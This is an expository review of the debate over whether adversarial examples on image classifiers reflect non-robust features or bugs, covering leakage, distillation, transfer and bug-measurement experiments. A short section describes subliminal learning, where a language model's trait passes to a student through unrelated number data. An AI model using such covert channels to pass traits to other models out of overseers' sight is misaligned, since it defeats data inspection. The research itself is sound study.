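To find out whether leakage really happens, Goh needed features that were certain to be robust. He took them from a linear model trained to be robust on CIFAR-10. Such a model has one set of weights for each of the ten classes, and each set gives a feature $f(x) = w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of the pixel values. An advantage of linear features is that nobody has to search for the worst attack, since a formula gives it. A perturbation with an L2 size of at most 0.25 can change $w \cdot x$ by at most 0.25 times the length of $w$, and it does so when it points along $w$. Therefore

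$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 0.25} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] - 0.25\,\|w\|_2$$

where $y$ is +1 for the class in question and −1 for the other nine.

The MIT paper defined robust features only for two classes, so Goh proposed two ways to extend the definition to ten. The first requires the quantity above to stay at or above zero for at least one class. The second requires that, for at least 80% of the test pictures, no perturbation of size 0.25 changes the prediction of the model that the features come from. His ten features met both conditions.

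He then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled pictures, using only these ten features, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. It was right 23.5% of the time after training on the random-label dataset and 6.81% of the time after training on the shifted-label dataset. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

The first result is evidence that leakage occurs. Goh described it as a weak lower bound, because ten weighted sums of pixels are a very limited set of features. A weighted sum can capture the tendency of plane pictures to be blue near the edges, but it cannot detect pointed ears that could be anywhere in the image. A deep network can compute such robust features and might learn more from their traces. Linear classifiers usually get only around 40% of CIFAR-10 right even when trained on the original photographs, so this one had little room to do better.

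The 23.5% could also be slightly too high as a measure of leakage, because a combination of robust features is not always robust. Suppose one feature measures visible fur and a second measures the same fur plus a tiny amount of some non-robust pattern. Both are robust, but subtracting one from the other leaves only the non-robust pattern, and a linear classifier can do this subtraction. Goh's guarantee covers the ten features but not the classifier built from them. It also covers perturbations only up to 0.25, while the attack that made the datasets could go up to 0.5. Finally, a test like this can show only that the information was there to be learned, and the MIT group's network may have learned mostly from something else.

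The 6.81% accuracy is below chance because these features are misleading in the shifted-label dataset, as in the worked example, and the classifier learned the misleading connection. If leaked traces had outweighed the visible content, accuracy should have risen above 10%. Goh called the result "negative leakage" and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on this dataset, as the MIT group had claimed. Testing ten linear features cannot rule out that a more complicated robust feature leaked useful information. But the argument from the worked example also applies to complicated features, as long as they are robust at the budget the attack used.

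### How much of the accuracy could leakage explain?

Goh compares the 23.5% with 88% and the 6.81% with 44%. The 88% and 44% should be the accuracies of the MIT group's full networks. The 44% matches the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues report for the shifted-label dataset. The 88% does not match their 63.3% for the random-label version of CIFAR-10, which is the right comparison because Goh's features and test pictures came from CIFAR-10. He may have read the wrong column of the table, which gives 87.9% for the random-label version of Restricted ImageNet, although the 87.68% for the rebuilt non-robust dataset would also round to 88%.

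The mistake makes leakage look less important than it was. Goh's classifier beat guessing by 13.5 percentage points and the full network beat guessing by 53.3, so the ten features recovered about a quarter of the gain. If the network's accuracy had been 88%, its gain would have been 78 points and the share about a sixth. These shares are rough, because accuracies from different sources of information do not simply add up.

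Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the concern was valid and said it was one of their main reasons for creating the shifted-label dataset. They argued that leakage does not affect their main thesis because that dataset controls for it. They still thought the random-label dataset showed that PGD changes real features of the data and that models can learn from pictures that look mislabelled to people. Both points still hold after Goh's test, but neither requires the features to be non-robust.

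They also changed the paper, which had said that the correlation between robust features and the new labels in the random-label dataset should be zero. The revised version says it should be approximately zero, with a footnote citing Goh on leakage. The simpler description is still in use. Crawford and colleagues, for example, write that only non-robust features predict the label in this dataset, which Goh's result contradicts.

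### Tests with deep networks

Goh suggested repeating his test with features from a robust deep network. The MIT paper's own control used perturbations from an adversarially trained model, which is close to what he suggested, although Ilyas and colleagues did not present it as a test of leakage. The control's results, 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted labels, are very similar to Goh's two figures, though he used a different method.

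The control roughly indicates how much accuracy leakage could explain. An attack on an adversarially trained model has to work mainly through robust features, since that model uses little else. An attack on a standard model can also change non-robust features, which is easier, so it probably uses less of its perturbation on robust ones. If that is right, leakage would explain an accuracy of about 25% on the random-label dataset, leaving most of the 63.3% unexplained. However, the control's accuracy had been falling during training and 25.2% is only the final figure, so leakage could explain more than that.

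Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, carried out the version that Goh had proposed, but on a different kind of attack. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a model misclassify many different pictures when added to them. The researchers used ImageNet photographs sorted into ten equal groups, so that guessing gives 10% accuracy, and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. When they repeated the random-label experiment with universal perturbations, a network trained from scratch reached only 26.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 78.7% for ordinary adversarial perturbations of the same size. The signal was so weak that leakage might have explained all of it.

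They then trained linear classifiers on the same pictures, using the second-to-last layer of various existing networks as the features. Features from an adversarially trained network gave 22.3% accuracy. Features from the standard network that had produced the perturbations gave 36.9%, and those from another standard network, trained from a different random start, gave 35.0%. Park and colleagues concluded that some leakage happens but cannot account for the whole signal.

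The results are consistent with substantial leakage. The robust features recovered about three quarters of the accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing that the network trained from scratch achieved. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the existing networks had already learned from correctly labelled photographs. This head start also explains how the standard features could beat the network trained from scratch. The gap between standard and robust features is better evidence, but VGG16, a standard network of another design, gave only 26.4%, so the choice of network also matters considerably.

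Park and colleagues also shifted the labels, a check that does not depend on borrowed features. A new network still reached up to 19.1% accuracy, well above chance, so some of the signal in universal perturbations must be non-robust. Park's team did not run the linear test on ordinary perturbations, where it would answer Goh's question most directly.

In another experiment, they scaled up a universal perturbation that pushed a standard model towards "bird". If the perturbation contained a faint trace of a robust feature, scaling it up enough should make an adversarially trained model react to it. The standard model answered "bird" more and more often, while the adversarially trained model did not respond at any strength. The adversarially trained model did respond to a perturbation made specifically against it, so it was not insensitive to all such patterns. This suggests that leakage contributes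 little here. The result is in slight tension with the 22.3% from the linear test, but the two experiments used different kinds of budget, and a slight average shift across thousands of pictures can be learnable without changing a model's answer on any one of them.

### Visible is not the same as robust

When Park and colleagues magnified their universal perturbations, they could recognise parts of the target class, such as the head of a bird. The recognisable patches were also the ones that fooled standard models most often. But even these patches had no effect on the adversarially trained model, however much the researchers amplified them. So a pattern can look like a bird to a person and still be non-robust in the paper's sense.

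The shifted-label dataset controls for features that stay correlated with the true class under the attack, but not for features that people would recognise if they were stronger. For example, a faint bird's head counts as non-robust if the attack can add or remove it within the allowed size of change, and a network could learn from it under either labelling rule.

Ordinary perturbations look like noise even when magnified, but Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found recognisable shapes in these as well. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they computed perturbations from 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged all 2,700. Averaging cancels the noise peculiar to each network and keeps what the perturbations have in common. For one of the attacks, a close relative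 of PGD, people who saw only the averaged perturbation and chose among 20 classes identified the object in the original photograph 80.7% of the time. A separate network, VGG-16, classified 56.0% of the averaged perturbations correctly, compared with 5.5% of perturbations from a single network. Guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

Menn and colleagues think such shapes help to explain why networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images. Their recognition test is only indirect evidence, because it used untargeted attacks, which are meant to produce any wrong answer. Those perturbations mostly contain a negative of the object already in the picture, which lowers its contrast, whereas leakage requires a trace of the target class. Menn and colleagues also report that targeted attacks tend to add features of another class, but the MIT datasets used perturbations from one network, without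 averaging to bring out a shape.

A more radical possibility is that the two kinds of feature are not separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, and look meaningless only when seen through an adversarial perturbation. If so, there may not always be a clear answer to whether a network learned from a leaked robust feature or a non-robust one. The shifted-label result would still show that networks can learn useful things from changes too small for people to notice, but the patterns behind those changes might be less strange than the 2019 paper suggested.

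## Was the new model only copying the old one?

Wallace (2019) raised a doubt about the classifier that the MIT group used to make the relabelled datasets, whereas Goh's doubt was about the pictures in them. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace argued that information about this classifier leaks into the new dataset, and that a second classifier trained on that dataset partly reconstructs the first. Wallace thought the MIT group had indirectly done distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an old one. Developers often do this on purpose to get a small model that behaves like a large one.

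In the shifted-label dataset, a fixed rule chooses the labels, so the labels alone contain no information about the old model. That information comes from the attack, which changes the pictures so that the old model gives nearly every one its assigned label. A network that fits this data therefore has to agree with the old model on tens of thousands of pictures. If that much agreement were enough to reproduce the old model, the new network would also do well on real photographs, whatever the perturbations contained.

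### Three demonstrations

Wallace left out the perturbations to show that they weren't needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 63.1% accuracy on the test set. He then had this network label all 50,000 training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, along with its wrong labels. A fresh ResNet-18 trained on these labelled 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. Its training data contained no correct labels or altered pictures, yet its advantage over guessing was about three quarters of the first network's.

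A new network can learn something useful from an old network's mistakes because the mistakes follow a pattern. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on many such pictures can learn the same association, which helps with real photographs as long as frogs tend to appear on green backgrounds.

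People can see a green background, and a tiny perturbation can't remove it. The second ResNet-18 may have learned entirely from visible features like this, so learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of non-robust features. The shifted-label dataset controls for this possibility, but Wallace's mislabelled photographs do not, because a horse labelled "frog" may share a visible feature with photographs of frogs.

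His second demonstration used points in a square instead of pictures. He placed 32 points at random, gave each one of two labels at random, and trained a small network until it got all 32 right. He then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate so that the network changed its answers, and trained a new network on the moved points, using those wrong answers as labels. The new network got 23 of the 32 original points right.

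A simpler case with points on a line shows how this can happen. Suppose the first network's boundary is at 0, with a red point at −0.05 and a blue point at 0.05. The attack pushes each point 0.1 across the boundary, and each takes the label of the side where it lands. The red point moves to 0.05 and is labeled "blue", while the blue point moves to −0.05 and is labeled "red", so the new points and labels match the original ones. A new network trained on them will put its boundary in about the same place and classify the original points correctly.

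The experiment was small, and guessing would get 23 or more right about one time in a hundred. The result is interesting mainly because the labels were random. No pattern in the square could predict a new point's label, so there were no useful features to learn, yet the second network still recovered part of the first one's boundary. However, Wallace tested the second network on the points that the first had memorised, whereas the MIT group tested on photographs that the old model had never seen, where copying memorised answers would not help.

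The third demonstration used two sets of small greyscale pictures, MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's clothing. Wallace trained a network to recognize digits with 99.1% accuracy, had it label the clothing pictures as digits, and trained a new network on those pictures and labels. The labels make no sense to a person. For example, one dress was labeled "8". The new network recognized real digits with 91.04% accuracy, or 94.5% after Wallace rescaled the clothing pictures to match the digits' average brightness and contrast.

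This is the clearest case of copying. A dress is an "8" only because the old network labeled it that way, so everything the new network learned about particular digits came from the old one. Presumably the old network responded to strokes and curves that also occur in clothing, and its labels showed which of these it associated with each digit.

### How well does the authors' reply hold up?

Engstrom and colleagues first replied that the new network could not have copied the old one's weights, since the two could differ in design. This is correct, but Wallace had written that the new model "somewhat" recovers the old model's features and comes to behave like it, not that it copies the weights.

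The MIT group argued that copying features is their own hypothesis. They added that ordinary training could itself be seen as distilling the people who labelled the data. On this point the two sides differ mostly in how they describe the same thing. Both think that a new network can pick up the old one's features from labels that look wrong to people. Wallace calls this distillation because the information comes from a model, and the MIT group calls it learning features because the information is useful on real photographs. Human labels do have a special status, though, because they define what counts as correct on the test set, whereas an old model's labels can be consistent and still be wrong.

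The next and more important step in the reply is the World 1 argument. A network that had learned only useless features would do badly on the test set. People labelled the test photographs, so the old model's quirks can't explain a high score on them.

This argument assumes that the new network learns only from what the attack changed. If the relabelled pictures instead revealed the old model's whole decision boundary, the new network would learn all of the old model's useful features, including those the attack had not changed. It could then do well on real photographs even if the attack had exploited a bug. Engstrom and colleagues recognised this as the one potentially problematic explanation of their results, and gave two arguments against it.

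The first is about how many labelled points it takes to determine a classifier. For a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, $d+1$ random points may be enough. Deep networks are far more flexible. Researchers measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. For deep networks, it is larger than the number of training points, so the labels can't fully specify the network. Engstrom and colleagues also cite Smitha Milli and colleagues, who could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

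This shows only that copying isn't guaranteed, so it may still happen. By the same count, 50,000 correctly labelled photographs don't determine a good classifier, yet standard training finds one. Wallace's clothing pictures didn't determine a digit classifier either, but the new network still learned to recognize digits. The failure with random noise may have more to do with noise lacking the edges and shapes found in pictures of clothing.

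The second argument comes from an experiment in Nakkiran's own comment. He built a dataset whose wrong labels also agree with the old model, but a network trained on it did not learn to classify real photographs. So agreement with the old model is not enough for a network to learn this. Some of Lau and colleagues' drone detectors learned the attacked labels but not how to recognise real drones, which suggests the same conclusion.

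A defender of distillation could reply that a new network copies only the parts of the old one that are easy to learn, but would then have to say which parts those are. The MIT group's answer is patterns in the data that predict the label, which different networks tend to find. Crawford and colleagues make a similar distinction between attacks that use features of the data and "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. A new network trained from scratch is unlikely to learn the second kind.

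The disagreement is therefore about what the perturbations contribute. Wallace's first and third experiments showed that they are not necessary for learning. But they could still contain useful information when they are present, and it is hard to explain the 43.7% accuracy from the shifted-label dataset without that information, unless the new network had recovered the old boundary as a whole. Later researchers worked out in more detail how that might happen.

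### A geometric account

The dimpled manifold model explains adversarial examples without referring to features. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) start from the observation that natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. They treat natural images as lying on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In their model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface. It then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. An attacker therefore only has to move an image slightly off the surface to cross the boundary.

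Shamir and colleagues apply this to a version of the MIT experiment with two classes, cats and guacamole, where the attack always aims for the other class. Suppose real photographs have height 0 and the first network's boundary passes a small distance ε from each of them. The attack moves every picture by 2ε, and a second network then learns from the moved pictures with switched labels.

| Real picture | First boundary | Height after the attack | New label | Second boundary |
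|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −ε | −2ε | Guacamole | −ε |
| Guacamole | +ε | +2ε | Cat | +ε |

Each network answers "cat" for anything above its boundary. As in the example with red and blue points, the second boundary must pass just above the moved cats, which are now labeled "guacamole", and just below the moved guacamoles. That is where the first boundary was, so the second network also labels a real cat "cat".

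Taken literally, the model undermines the MIT group's argument about World 1. If every real photograph has height 0, height can't predict the label, so it isn't a useful feature. The attack changes only height, yet the second network learns to classify real photographs by recovering the shape of the boundary. This works on new photographs only if the dimples extend to pictures that neither network has seen, which is assumed in the sketch. Real photographs may also lie slightly off the surface, in ways that correlate with their class.

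Shamir and colleagues call their view complementary to the MIT paper's. They associate directions off the surface with non-robust features and directions along it with robust ones. But they describe non-robust features as "non-indicative", whereas the MIT definition requires such features to predict the label.

Their measurements support parts of the geometric picture. When they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from the test photographs to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then levelled off. They also approximated the image surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. They used it to split perturbations into a part off the surface and a part along it. The part off the surface looked like noise and caused nearly all of the misclassification. The part along the surface had little effect on the classifier but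 made sense to a person. In an attack meant to turn a plane into a ship, for example, it coloured the grass blue like the sea.

The account does not explain why attacks transfer between networks, which Shamir and colleagues list as the main open problem. It also makes Nakkiran's dataset hard to explain, because his perturbations cross the first network's boundary too, but a new network learns nothing useful from them. The sketch has only one direction off the surface, while real images have thousands, and which one the attack uses apparently matters.

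### A theory of learning from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out mathematically what a very simple network learns from relabelled adversarial examples. The network has one hidden layer and two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Its training pictures are nearly orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two of them pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives a number close to zero. If training goes on long enough, the network's answer for a new picture $z$ is the sign of

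$$F(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$$

Here $x_n$ is a training picture, $\lambda_n$ is a positive weight, and $\langle x_n, z\rangle$ is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products, which is large when the two pictures are alike. The network in effect compares $z$ with each training picture and takes a weighted vote.

This formula gives the most effective perturbation. To push a picture towards "cat", the attacker adds faint copies of all the cat pictures and subtracts faint copies of all the dog pictures. The perturbation consists entirely of training data, although the sum of thousands of pictures may look like noise.

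Kumano and colleagues then derived the rule that a second network learns from the perturbed pictures with new labels $t_n$. Its answer is the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}$$

where $\lambda'_n$ are the second network's weights and ε is the size of the perturbation. The first term comes from the visible content of the mislabelled pictures. The second is the old network's own decision function, multiplied by a positive constant.

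So in this simple network, the two sides of the 2019 argument are describing the same thing. The second network copies the first, since $F$ appears in its formula. But $F$ is built from the training pictures and their correct labels, so the second network is copying information about the classes.

A simplified calculation shows how a faint perturbation can outweigh the visible content. Take $N$ orthogonal pictures of equal length $R$ and give them all the same weight. The sum of the cats minus the dogs is a pattern of length $R\sqrt{N}$. Now add a perturbation of length ε to each picture and switch all the labels. The visible content adds up to the same pattern with the opposite sign, which would make every answer wrong. The perturbations all lie along the original pattern, so they add up to a length of $N\varepsilon$ in the right direction. They win if

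$$N\varepsilon > R\sqrt{N}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \varepsilon > \frac{R}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 10,000 pictures, the perturbation has to be only a little over one hundredth as long as the picture. Its pattern is the same in every picture, while the visible content varies.

The theorem's conditions, however, limit ε to about the size of this threshold, so with switched labels it can't guarantee which term is larger. With random labels the visible content has no consistent direction, and for most new pictures the second term dominates as the training set grows. Kumano and colleagues could therefore prove the random-label result, except for new pictures that closely resemble a few of the training pictures. For switched labels they also had to assume that standard classifiers rely mainly on non-robust features, which is close to what the MIT experiment was supposed to establish.

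They also tested real networks on three datasets. The table shows the networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures after training on L2 perturbations. Guessing would score 10%. In the last column, the attack started from random noise instead of photographs.

| Dataset | Random labels | Shifted labels | Perturbed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
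| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

The 42.8% is close to the MIT group's 43.7%. An L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10 with shifted labels gave 51.5%, more than twice the 23.7% in Nakkiran's run, so L-infinity attacks do not always give a figure as low as his.

The experiments with noise test whether a network can learn from perturbations alone, without any visible content. A network trained on perturbed noise classified 27.9% of handwritten digits correctly, though it had never seen a digit. On CIFAR-10, the same method did no better than chance. Kumano and colleagues suspect that noise is too unlike photographs for the new network to find patterns that carry over. This could also explain why Milli and colleagues failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from noise.

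In a later paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) dropped the requirement that the pictures be nearly orthogonal. The new results hold for any data distribution if the network is wide enough, but they still apply only to two-layer networks. Neither theory shows whether people can perceive the features involved, and the first sets aside the question of whether the perturbations are robust or non-robust.

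### Subliminal learning in language models

A separate line of research has since found that language models can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
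2. They collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on these requests and answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for example what its favourite animal is.

The student model often outputs the teacher model's favourite, although it was trained only on numbers. The effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original model.

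Cloud and colleagues also produced a version with handwritten digits, which *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) describes. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to read digits using only the digit outputs. The student then sees random noise and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs. Afterwards it can read digits, even though it has never seen a digit or the teacher's answer for one.

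In this experiment, the teacher and student began with identical weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that under this condition, a single training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction that does not oppose the teacher's own learning. Their theorem can't explain Wallace's results, because he gave each new network fresh random weights. The MIT group even changed the network's design.

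The difference makes sense given what the students learn from. Wallace's labels named the digits directly, so his new network could learn which patterns meant "8". The student in the noise experiment never trains its digit outputs. Those outputs can be right only if they already fit the teacher's way of representing digits, and starting from the same point as the teacher ensures that they do.

Brockers and colleagues confirmed that the outputs are what matter. They gave the student's inner layers new random weights, and it still learned to read digits if it had enough extra outputs to match. A student with a different kind of network also learned. But when they randomised the weights leading to the ten digit outputs, accuracy fell to chance.

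Researchers still disagree about whether the teacher and student language models need a common starting point. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, think they do. They argue that the teacher's preference for owls changes the numbers it generates through accidental connections in its weights, and that only a student with the same connections can learn the preference from those numbers. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove noise causes the effect in unaltered models.

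In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a common starting point helps a great deal but is not necessary. They trained many students on number lists and counted those that came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs passed this test, and the median student among them became 35.3 percentage points more likely to name the animal. When the two models differed in both starting weights and training data order, 19% passed and the median gain was 0.8 points.

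Some of what passes between models may be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, keeping only how often the teacher began a list with each number. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. In the OLMo family of models, it preserved only 5% to 36%, so most of the effect there depended on more than these frequencies.

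## Can a perturbation fool a model without carrying anything useful?

In their answer to Wallace, the MIT group used a dataset from Nakkiran's comment, whose perturbations fool one network almost every time but teach a new network nothing useful about real photographs. Nakkiran built it to find out whether an attack has to change useful features. The experiments with relabelled pictures had shown that ordinary PGD does change them. But PGD follows whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, so those experiments could not show whether another attack could fool a network without changing useful features.

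### An attack that spares other networks

Nakkiran gives the example of an image of a dog that an attacker wants a network to label "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue background, so the gradient towards "plane" probably makes the image slightly bluer, and other networks that have learned about planes will also respond to this change. Another part of the gradient may reflect only quirks of this one network. PGD follows both parts, but Nakkiran wanted perturbations that used only the second.

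Nobody can separate the two parts by looking at a gradient, so he used other networks to do it.

1. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard training. This is the network he attacked, $f$.
2. He trained ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, for the same task from fresh random weights.
3. For a picture $x$ of a dog, he computed the pixel changes that lower $f$'s loss for "plane", and the changes that lower the ten networks' average loss for "dog".
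4. He added these together, took a small step in the combined direction, and projected the picture back into the budget. He repeated this ten times.

The attack therefore minimises

$$L(f, x, \text{plane}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, \text{dog})$$

Making the dog bluer would lower the first term, but it would also move the other ten networks towards "plane" and raise the second term, so the attack would gain little. The attack gains most from changes that affect $f$ but not the other ten, so the procedure should keep features that all the networks share out of the perturbation.

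Nakkiran then tested the pictures on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not one of the ten. The table shows how often each network gave the label the attacker wanted.

| Attack | Budget | Attacked network | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD | L2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack | L2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

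The new attack worked almost as well on its target, but transfer to other networks nearly disappeared. The result in the last column is surprising because the attack had no access to the new network. Ten networks were apparently enough to represent what a ResNet-18 usually learns from CIFAR-10.

### What a new network learned from these pictures

Nakkiran next repeated the shifted-label experiment with his own perturbations. The new network's predictions matched the shifted labels on 75.9% of test photographs for the L-infinity attack and 70.8% for the L2 attack, so it had learned to give the visible object the shifted label. Its predictions matched the true labels on only 2.5% and 2.8%, compared with 23.7% and 33.2% for ordinary PGD.

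If the perturbations had made no difference, the experiment would only have renamed the classes, and agreement with the shifted labels should have been about 95%. So the perturbations interfered with learning somehow, though not in a way that helped the network find the true labels.

The 2.5% does not prove that the perturbations contain nothing useful. The second term of the loss rewards changes that make a dog look more like a dog to the other ten networks, and these changes may include non-robust features of dogs. In the shifted-label dataset, images with those features are labelled "frog", which would push the new network further towards the wrong answers. The score could be low because of misleading features rather than a lack of useful ones.

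In a later replication, Crawford and colleagues used the same kind of attack with random labels as well as shifted ones. With random labels, any extra dog features appear about equally often under every label, so they can't mislead the network in a consistent direction. In that case, accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 11.3% with this attack, hardly better than guessing, and 62.0% with ordinary perturbations. With shifted labels, the corresponding figures were 7.8% and 33.4%.

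The 11.3% accuracy also counts against another explanation, that the attack exploits a useful pattern only the attacked network learned. Such an attack would not transfer to other networks, but a new network trained on pictures where this pattern predicts the label should learn it and then do noticeably better than chance.

Nakkiran concluded that both kinds of adversarial example the MIT group described exist. He wrote that standard PGD finds features, "but bugs are abundant as well". His attack found a bug close to nearly every picture, which supports the word "abundant". He also made an artificial set of black and white images to show that a network can become vulnerable even when the data have no non-robust features.

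### How much did the authors concede?

Engstrom and colleagues replied with a list of "non-claims", things they had not meant to say. The first was "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs". They pointed out that earlier theoretical papers had proved that overfitting and high dimensionality can produce adversarial examples, and they thanked Nakkiran for showing that readers might naturally misunderstand them. Their thesis was that fixing the bugs in models will not by itself eliminate adversarial examples, which is true if some of them come from useful features.

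The paper's wording made the misunderstanding easy. Its title says that adversarial examples "are not bugs", and its abstract says that they "can be directly attributed to" non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues kept this wording in the version that cites Nakkiran's comment. The Distill reply makes the much narrower claim that non-robust features are "at least partially" responsible for the vulnerability.

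The experiments support the narrower claim that useful features are one source of vulnerability. They tested perturbations from PGD, so they could not show that useful features are the only source. The narrower claim still rules out the hopeful version of World 1, in which better training methods would eventually remove the problem without changing what models rely on. It does not establish what proportion of successful attacks use bugs. If nearly all of them did, fixing the bugs would be most of the work of making models robust, even though the MIT group's thesis would still be true.

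### Why attacks transfer

The MIT group welcomed Nakkiran's result because it fitted their explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. They argued that non-robust features are patterns in the data, so two networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data will probably learn similar ones. A perturbation that reverses such a feature in one network will then reverse it in the other.

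Ilyas and colleagues supported this with their plot of five network designs. The designs that learned more from the shifted-label dataset were also easier to fool with attacks made for a ResNet-50. An appendix shows the same trend when attacks count as successes only if they produced the intended label.

With only five points, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Some designs may also be better at learning from weak signals.

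Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's dataset to the plot and reported that it "fits neatly onto the trendline". The dataset is valuable mainly because it came from an intervention. The five designs differ from one another in many ways, but Nakkiran kept the design the same and changed the attack so that it no longer transferred, and the useful learning disappeared too. Across his four runs, true-label accuracy also rose with the transfer rate, as expected. The accuracies were 2.5%, 2.8%, 23.7% and 33.2% at transfer rates of 0.8%, 1.7%, 52.1% and 82.5%.

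This makes the link between transfer and useful features much more convincing, but it doesn't prove that all transfer comes from useful features. Nakkiran's method removes anything the networks share, including any flaws they have in common from training on the same task. Shared flaws alone could not explain why a new network trained on ordinary perturbations can classify real photographs, but they could account for part of the transfer.

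### How common are bugs in ordinary attacks?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the proportion that the 2019 exchange had left open. To identify adversarial bugs, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and compared the copies' average output before and after the attack:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{before}}),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{after}})\big)}{\rho}$$

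Here $\tilde f$ is the average output of the four copies, a list of class probabilities. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes, for example real dogs and real frogs. A value of 1 means that the attack changed the copies' average output as much as replacing the dog with a frog typically would. A value near 0 means that the attack barely changed that output, so it probably exploited a flaw specific to one network.

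They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD and counted only the attacks that changed its prediction. In the table, values below 0.10 count as bugs, the loosest of the three cut-offs they report. The last two columns are for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly.

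| L-infinity budget | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: bugs among successful attacks | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

For the standard network, most of the successful attacks at the smallest budget were bugs, but at 8/255 almost none were. Bugs still existed at 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack found one for almost every picture, but ordinary PGD seldom uses them when the budget is large enough to change features of the data. Crawford and colleagues suggest that this is because predictive features shape the loss throughout training and so strongly influence its gradient.

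They also estimated how large a perturbation must be to fool the network by changing a picture's data features. For the standard network, the average L2 size was 0.38. The MIT group allowed perturbations of up to 0.5, so it makes sense that theirs mostly contained features. For an adversarially trained network, the average was 1.61.

The SAM results are close to a direct test of the MIT group's thesis, because this training method seems to remove bugs and little else. Data features were as easy to change as in the standard network, with the same average of 0.38. Accuracy under the weakest attack rose by almost 13 percentage points, but the network remained completely vulnerable to slightly larger perturbations, with no improvement at 5/255 and above. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, SAM also sharply reduced the share of bugs, but accuracy at 8/255 rose only from 4.0% to 8.3%.

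All of this depends on whether the measure separates bugs from features, which Crawford and colleagues checked in two ways. First, they replicated Nakkiran's experiment and found that perturbations with little effect on the copies teach a new network almost nothing. Second, they altered adversarial examples with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. A network trained this way should rely on features that survive such changes. After the changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the label the attacker wanted. Of the examples made with Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

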